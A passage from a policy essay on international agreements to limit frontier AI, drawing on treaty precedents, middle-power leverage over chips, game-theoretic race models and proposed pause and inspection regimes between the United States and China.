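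China's absence did weaken the treaty. As a non-member, China had not promised to keep nuclear weapons technology to itself, and American officials concluded in 1983 that it was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan, India and Israel have never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later.

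The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began without China, but it included both superpowers from the start, and China in 1970 was a poor country with a small arsenal. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that a global AI agreement could begin without one of the great powers, though people sometimes cite it as proof. China in 2026 is one of the two leaders in AI, so its position resembles that of the Soviet Union in 1968. China also had to give up very little when it joined the treaty, because the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 were allowed to keep them. An AI limit would require China to stop doing something it does now. The countries more comparable to China in 1970 are those such as France or South Korea, which could join a pact between Washington and Beijing some years later without ruining it.

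### A landmine ban without the three largest armies

The Ottawa Convention is the clearest case of countries going ahead without major powers. Canada led the negotiations, and 122 states signed the ban on anti-personnel landmines in December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty needed 40 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force and had them within a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Today it binds 162 states and 35 remain outside, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

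Thirty-two states have finished clearing their land of mines, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in 2026, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA in *انسحابات أوروبية تهز معاهدة حظر الألغام وسط ارتفاع الضحايا عالمياً*. The clearance makes a farmer in Croatia safer whatever Russia does. The mine ban also seems to have influenced some states outside it. The United States limited its own use of landmines for several years without joining.

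But the powers that stayed out could undo much of this. Russia has used landmines on a huge scale since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, became the first countries to leave the treaty. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines, and the Trump administration reversed the American limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

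The five countries kept their promise not to use landmines for years, then dropped it when a neighbour that had never made the same promise became an obvious threat. Landmines are cheap, and an army can replace them fairly quickly. A country that had given up frontier AI for ten years would find it far harder to catch up. Its generals would know that in advance, so they would probably resist joining, or want to leave at the first sign of trouble.

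### The case for starting without Washington and Beijing

Supporters of an early start can accept most of this history and still think waiting is worse. If nobody may begin until the United States and China agree, two governments that distrust each other decide how much risk everyone else faces. Those two governments also have the most to gain from continuing AI development. People in Brazil or Kenya would suffer as much from an AI that escaped human control, and they have no say in whether anyone builds it.

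Many countries would also give up little by starting early. Neither South Korea nor France, for example, is about to train a model beyond the frontier, so promising today not to do so would barely constrain them. As training gets cheaper, such promises will become harder to obtain.

Having a text already prepared can help governments act quickly in an emergency. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards. They moved that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had drawn up guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. If a serious AI accident frightened the US and China into acting, they might use whatever draft was available.

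Several recent proposals give a larger part to middle powers, countries that have real influence but are not superpowers. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they should act together on AI and other issues rather than each bargain alone with a superpower. Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", in which states would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. But Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, expects to need both the US and China, so the compact is more a way to include them than to bypass them.

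*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their money, chips and researchers to build their own advanced AI. That might win them a place in any negotiation, but it would also create another frontier developer, which negotiators of a later agreement would have to persuade to stop.

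*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, proposes the most ambitious plan. A coalition of middle powers would restrict dangerous AI research at home and check one another's compliance. It would then use export controls and sanctions against any country that continued the research, including the superpowers. As the coalition grew, the sanctions would hurt more and staying out would become less attractive. In Barrett's terms, the coalition would try to do what the ozone treaty did, but without the two largest AI producers as members.

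### What the middle powers could withhold

In theory, a few countries could stop the growth of frontier AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses those machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor in these chips. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all stopped deliveries, American companies could keep running their existing chips but could buy very few new ones.

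Much of this pressure has already been used against China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines there since 2019, and China has spent heavily on making its own equipment. The coalition could still hurt Chinese chipmakers by cutting off older machines, spare parts and repairs, but Beijing would probably see this as another American measure and work harder on its own equipment. Offering access to Dutch machines might do more, because China would value it greatly, perhaps enough to discuss limits in return. The Netherlands can't make this offer alone, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources built in California, and Washington claims the right to control exports of equipment that depends on American technology.

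The coalition would have more to withhold from the United States, but it would be much more afraid to do so. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion, and American troops are stationed in South Korea. Either government would be very unlikely to stop chip deliveries to the United States over an AI treaty. An embargo would also do enormous damage to their own economies, since American customers bring in most of TSMC's revenue. Everyone involved knows this, so the threat would be less believable than the one made by the ozone treaty's members, who would have benefited from carrying theirs out.

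Retaliation can be quick even when the dispute is small. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared that the owner would move technology abroad. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers ran short of chips, and within two months the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia's chips are cheap and use old technology, and a dispute over the most advanced chips would be far more serious.

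Access to European customers looks like a more practical tool. The European Union has about 450 million people, and since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer the most powerful models there to assess and reduce the risks. Many American companies would rather follow such rules than lose the market. But these rules apply to models sold in Europe, and a limit on capability has to cover training anywhere, even of models that are never sold. Europe could refuse to admit any company that had exceeded the limit anywhere in the world. That would hurt OpenAI or Google, but it would probably start a trade war. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought unfair to American companies, and Europe's data centres run mainly on American chips. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a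 Good Start* gives the same warning about a proposal to enforce climate limits with a tariff on outsiders, which might work but could provoke retaliation.

Middle powers are therefore unlikely to force either government to accept a limit, but they might make one more attractive. If the most capable of the other countries had already promised to stay within the limit and had let inspectors into their data centres, a joint American and Chinese pause could gain much more time, and engineers and investors would have fewer places to move to. This would not persuade a president who does not want a limit, but it might help one who wants a limit and has to convince others.

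### Choosing a clause for an AI treaty

The middle powers could protect themselves by having their treaty take effect only after the United States and China ratify it. A share rule like Montreal's would not be a workable way to do this, though it would tactfully avoid naming the two countries. The United States has 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. China has only 10%, so its ratification would be necessary only if the threshold exceeded 90%. The two powers together hold 82%, so the treaty would then also need the countries that own about half of the remaining chips, and several of those countries might have a veto.

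It would be simpler to name the United States and China as the countries that must ratify before the treaty enters into force. This would give each a formal veto, but each can already block a limit on frontier AI in practice. The drafters would have to avoid adding more countries, since every country on the list can ask for something in return for ratifying. They should also allow the states that have ratified to change the list before the treaty enters into force, because new developers may appear elsewhere. The test-ban treaty gives its members no such power, and it has still not entered into force after thirty years.

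## How a race changes what each government will accept

A clause that names the United States and China protects a treaty's other members, but it gives neither power a reason to ratify. Each will ratify only if it prefers a shared limit to continuing to race, and that depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Researchers usually study this kind of problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Those who have applied it to AI reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous racing is and how much the winner would gain.

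### Why a close race is a careless one

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) sets out the model that later authors build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.6 runs a 40% risk of disaster.

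How much safety the leader gives up depends on the size of its lead and on how much the teams would hate to lose to each other. In the model, this enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. These options are equally good, so it gains nothing by trying to overtake. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

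This is close to Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. It also suggests that defending that lead with export controls could cause the leader to cut its safety, because the controls may increase the enmity as well as the lead. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while the enmity grew from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader would cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.5.

The race is also more dangerous when the teams know how skilled each of them is. If two teams are completely hostile and skill counts for as much as risk-taking, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and 67% when both know everyone's. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. These percentages depend on the model's settings and are not forecasts, but the result is a problem for proposals to put inspectors in data centres. It would be safer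 for inspectors to report only whether a country was within the limit, not how close its best model was to the other side's.

Teams in this model can choose how careful to be, but they cannot decline to build the AI, and one of them always wins. The model therefore leaves out the choice that a treaty to limit capability would offer governments.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who favour racing often argue that if their country doesn't build advanced AI, its rival will, and that this would be worse. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. A promise to stop is then worth little unless someone punishes the side that breaks it.

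Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two countries instead face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. They accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. But they argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres first. An AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if nobody controlled it, and the very fast progress needed to give one country such an advantage would leave little time for testing. Even if the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow democracy at home.

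In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is above 1/9. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect. But the 1/9 threshold depends on the 10, which they chose to represent how much better mutual restraint would be.

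They also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It should go ahead, despite the risk to everyone. In this situation, a government has reason to hold back only if it believes its restraint will affect what the other does.

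*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, then revises them one at a time to show how the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.

| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
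|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, so the trust dilemma appears only in the last row. An advocate of racing could accept all the dangers of a race and still reject the conclusion by doubting that cooperation would achieve much. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may concede too much to the advocate. They include the danger of racing only where both countries race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI.

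Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, model the race in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Despite the title, their model covers both kinds of game, according to a later paper. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

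Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races might be overtaken anyway, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, and armed forces might let machines make decisions that people would make too slowly. Rendall et al. are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would attack to stop a rival's AI programme, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and few would bomb a nuclear-armed country over what look like ordinary data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk.

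### When each game applies

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two governments that each choose once, to race or to pause. The payoffs depend on four variables, so the governments play different games in different circumstances.

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 for equal rivals, and a larger gap gives the leader a better chance of winning.
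- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win than to lose. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, uses the same units and falls on both countries. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations one side always succeeds, so in practice σ measures how much luck decides who wins.

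A country that races is faster, but it faces a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, compared with none if it pauses and still wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5%. The surveys did not ask about a race between governments.

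The appendix gives the value of C above which each government prefers to pause. Let P be its chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ, which measures how much a country gains by racing while the other pauses. With e ≈ 2.718, a government pauses

- if its rival pauses and C > (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- if its rival races and C > (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

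For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. Both countries race if C is below 1.59, face a trust dilemma if it is between the thresholds, and pause if it is above 8.86. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16, because luck then matters more relative to speed. A country that races alone wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when it is 0.2.

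In the fourth outcome only the follower races, which can happen only if the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 again. If C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower then races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Both race if C is below that range, and both pause if it is above. Nobody knows how to convert a real lead of seven months to the model's scale, so the model cannot show which outcome applies to the United States and China.

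A more serious limitation is that the paper's "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to the moratorium in its title. If two equal rivals both pause, each still has a 50% chance of winning, so one of them ends up with superintelligence, built safely. A moratorium that nobody expected to end in victory might be less attractive to a government that wants to win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and new government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but most of it is Western, and founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a technological lead.

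### A worked example

A simpler example, not taken from these papers, shows how beliefs about risk change the game. Two equally matched countries each choose to race or pause. Winning alone is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. Each country that races adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe, in which neither country wins and each gets a payoff of −C.

If the other country pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5. Racing wins for certain unless it causes a catastrophe, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore better if C is below about 2.33.

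If the other country races, pausing is worth −0.15C, because the country that pauses loses and still faces its rival's 15% risk. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and each then has an even chance of winning. Racing is therefore worth 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C, or 0.36125 − 0.2775C. It is better than pausing if 0.1275C is less than 0.36125, or C is below about 2.83.

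| Payoff to a country | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |
| It pauses alone | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |

When C is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone wouldn't sustain a treaty, because each country would gain 0.2 by breaking it. The members would also need a penalty worth more than that, such as sanctions, and a good chance of catching violators. When C is 2.5, each country wants to do what the other does, so inspections might be enough if they were fairly convincing, because pausing is the better choice only if the other country is at least 63% likely to pause. When C is 4, each country pauses whatever the other does, and a treaty mainly records what both already want.

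Governments may also disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose both agree on how bad one would be, with C equal to 3. Whatever the other does, a government will race if it puts the risk from its own programme below 12.5% and pause if it puts that risk above about 14.3%. If one government believed the risk was 10% and the other believed it was 20%, the first would race while the second paused.

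In this example, the risk from the rival's programme does not affect a government's choice, because the government faces that risk whether or not it races too. Warning American officials that Chinese AI is unsafe would therefore give them no reason to pause; they would have to believe that American AI is unsafe.

The trust dilemma covers a much narrower range in the simpler example than in the model by Roussel and colleagues, mainly because a second racer adds more danger in the example. In the model, only the winner's carelessness matters. A government that joins a race raises the chance of catastrophe from about 12% to 15%, so it has little reason to hold back alone. In the simpler example, joining raises the chance from 15% to almost 28%. The model's assumption fits if the main danger is the first superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that loses the race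 may continue and build its own, and then a second racer adds considerable danger.

### What the leader fears and what the follower fears

Unequal rivals value mutual restraint differently. Suppose a pause that freezes their positions is worth 0.7 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower, with everything else in the example unchanged. The leader would keep to the pause if C were above 1, but the follower would do so only if C were above about 3.67. The follower must therefore fear a catastrophe much more than the leader does before it will accept the same terms.

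The government in the lead mainly fears a pause that the other side ignores or breaks. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, called the possibility that China won't slow down his "toughest dilemma".

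The follower has reason to fear a pause even if everyone complies with it. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) reports that Zhang Xuanming, who researches Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote that a general pause threatened to close the frontier before newer companies could compete. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount". Better inspections would not ease this fear, so the follower would need something in return for staying behind, or terms that let it catch up.

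Amodei's proposal in September offered the opposite. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, along with a slowdown, he asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from China and to restrict its access to data centres abroad. Exame reported that he expected such measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. This is consistent from the leader's side, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety, but someone who only wanted to keep China behind could have proposed the same package. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that companies which find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. A state newspaper has obvious reasons to print this, but the example above gives his suspicion some support, because a freeze favours the leader whatever the motive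 for proposing it.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for lengthening the American lead. He argued that the United States could use part of it to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan would work only if China let this happen without attacking and then accepted American terms. The US government would also have to choose to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that.

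### Whether there is a race

Some critics think the race is largely a story. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors were almost entirely responsible for constructing and promoting the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit when politicians think regulation would help China. The US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has loosened controls on some powerful chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies gave away many of their best models.

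Even if all this is right, talk of a race could help cause one. In a trust dilemma, a government races because it expects the other to race, so a speech about winning can give the other side a reason to start. President Trump's line that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" may therefore affect what Beijing does, even if Washington's own policy is less consistent. A payoff table can't show whether China is in fact racing, which requires evidence about its companies and government.

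Supporters of a pause can have interests too. The model by Roussel and colleagues has seven authors, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Readers can check the equations themselves, but the choice of 15% and the claim that fear of losing control is growing deserve more caution.

### Who decides, and on what numbers

All these models treat a country or a team as one person with one set of wishes. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, because an American president also has to win elections, which can make short-term advantages matter more to him than the country's long-term interest. If C is 4 for the country but an official gives it half its weight because the catastrophe would probably come after he had left office, he will act as if C were 2 and, in the worked example, race when he should pause.

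Katzke and Futerman's argument about the third danger, the concentration of power, has a similar problem. They treat it as harmful to the country that wins, and it would be for most of its citizens. But the people who decide whether to race might be the ones who would gain that power, which could give them a reason to continue.

Domestic politics can also favour restraint. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. A president who agreed could find that a treaty is popular. The models are probably better at showing what is in a country's interest than at predicting what its government will do.

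The payoff tables also depend heavily on invented numbers. Nobody has measured C, and reasonable people could give it almost any value. Someone who regards human extinction as infinitely bad would pause at any risk above zero, but governments have lived with the risk of nuclear war for decades and don't reason this way. The tables therefore can't settle whether the two countries should race, but they are useful for finding out which assumption two people disagree about.

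These games are also simplified in that each country chooses only once, while real governments choose repeatedly. Repeated choices help two countries keep a deal, unless AI advances too quickly for one side to respond when the other breaks it. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a repeated game, pausing would remain rational until a little more safety was worth less than the chance to get ahead of the rival. A pause might therefore hold for a while, then collapse when one government decided that AI had become safe enough.

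### What the winner would get

The fear of losing depends on the idea that the winner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this for several reasons. AI improves gradually, so a country with slightly weaker AI may still be able to defend itself. Followers can catch up by learning from the leader's models or stealing them. AI companies generally reach the second or third level on a common five-level security scale, while stopping a determined state from stealing models requires the fifth. A desperate rival could also sabotage data centres. If AI improved so quickly that none of this mattered, humans would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would have won.

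According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. They add that governments may still act rashly if they believe these weapons are vulnerable.

A smaller prize makes restraint more attractive. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, lowering the prize (W) from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.81 and 5.9. Neither government would then have to fear a catastrophe as much to agree to a pause, and each would lose less if the other cheated.

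But countries also compete for prizes far short of world domination, including exports, better weapons and influence over other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum exclude this ordinary competition from their definition of a race. The competitive edge that Johnson wants to keep may be only an advantage in this ordinary competition. A government with such modest aims could accept that no one will ever win the race and still refuse to slow down, because it expects to benefit from each new model and doesn't believe the next one will be the dangerous one.

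## What terms the United States and China could both accept

Even a government that fears the next model needs terms it could sign with a rival it does not trust. Two groups have worked out such terms in detail. Scher and colleagues propose halting development almost immediately, for as long as necessary, perhaps decades. In Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the American non-profit AI Futures Project, the two countries supervise development together for some years and then pause it for five.

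### A ceiling with two vetoes

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China could loosen the rules alone. Their governments are the first members of an executive council, which acts only when all its members agree. A technical body under the council runs the inspections. Its director can change the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

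The vetoes also protect a government that cheats. A government that suspects a secret site can ask for a "challenge inspection", and if the council agrees, the other must open the site within 24 hours. China could therefore block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one at home, though refusing would make either look guilty. The draft partly makes up for this by having each government run its own checks with satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Neither may hide sites from the other's satellites, and both receive everything the technical body learns.

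Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside monitored sites, could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the training ceiling of 10²⁴. For any run between those two figures, the developer must show its code and data to the technical body and use only training methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it starts. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because otherwise a company could keep improving a model that was already over the limit.

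Members would have 120 days to find and register their larger groups of chips. After that, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. The council could also cap annual chip production so that no country could build up a stock and then leave the agreement.

Enforcement starts with sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the attack was proportionate. Most treaties leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat deters better. It might deter a small country outside the agreement, but it is close to useless between the United States and China, because neither would promise in advance to tolerate an air strike on its own territory. If one did strike the other, both would also sit on the council that reviews the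 strike, each with a veto.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments did not act. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040 (Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026).

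During the pause under Plan A, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Each government continues to regulate its own companies while the other side verifies, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head. Governments would give up less sovereignty this way than if a foreign inspector had to approve each training run. But Plan A also requires companies to make their research transparent, so they would lose most of their trade secrets.

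Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". The scenario is consistent with this, as only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives two reasons why the project rejects a permanent pause. Such a pause would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps leading to a race in worse circumstances than today's, and the longer it lasted, the more time a secret project would have to succeed.

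Scher and colleagues reply, reasonably, that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one, so a government that plans to stop later may stop too late. Waiting also makes the inspectors' job harder. Today they would mainly have to stop people from training new models. By 2035 they would also have to monitor what existing models were doing, because a model as good as the best human experts could do AI research itself. But Plan A requires much less of governments in its early years, and neither government is close to accepting a halt that might last decades.

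### How long there is to answer a secret advance

Any pause would hold only if each side could respond in time when the other cheated. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to study how much time each side would have to respond and how that time would change as the pause went on.

Gan starts with a follower whose models are six months behind the leader's. Scher and colleagues assume it would need six months to catch up, but Gan estimates 12, because part of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already found out. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and the follower gains 1 point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it each month. When the gap is 3 points, the follower gains only 0.4 a month from the leader, and near the end it gains little more than 0.2 a month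 in total. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

Gan took the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to find how much of the follower's progress must come from learning from the leader, which was 81% at the start. A follower keeping pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

During a pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue to add chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips. A programme that started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, while one that started two years later would need less than six.

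Gan then works out when inspections stop being worthwhile. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a race, and 3.2 from an unanswered secret advance. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance at 32%, which takes more effort. Neither country will accept an inspection burden greater than 1.5, because that is all it gains by pausing instead of racing.

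| Month of the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of sufficient monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than pay it. If they also commit to doing the same amount of safety research, the pause becomes more valuable to both and holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8, by which point a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause's planned end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering cheating, the pause holds for only 14.8 months instead of 18.9.

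These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself and says that no evidence guides some of those choices. They don't show that a real pause would last a year and a half. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it counts against Plan A, whose pause is meant to last 60 months.

An agreement is harder to reach if the two countries are closer in compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the example's prices no agreement could start, though one could at half the price. American officials usually value China's chip shortage because it keeps China behind, but it would also make a pause easier to police.

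The most obvious remedy is to stop adding chips. In Gan's model, the time to catch up shrinks only because compute grows, so the cap on chip production in the draft by Scher and colleagues could slow or even stop that decline. Companies would dislike the cap because they also need new chips to serve more customers with their existing models.

A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that believes a breakout could end its independence, or everyone's life, will probably want a chance of discovery closer to 90%. By Gan's formula, monitoring that gave each government a 90% chance of catching the other in time would cost each of them about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

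A great shared danger gives both sides more reason to sign but less reason to punish cheating, so the threat to restart the race can also be empty. When Gan reruns his example with the risks from his main scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. The agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

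In the model, a follower that secretly overtakes a paused leader falls behind again once the leader restarts, because the leader has far more chips. The shrinking window is therefore a problem only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for use in a cyberattack, and not just as a way to finish first.

### Inspections that expose too much

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but not the information it might reveal, which may be the larger obstacle. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms agreement must let inspectors see enough to be confident that the other side is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

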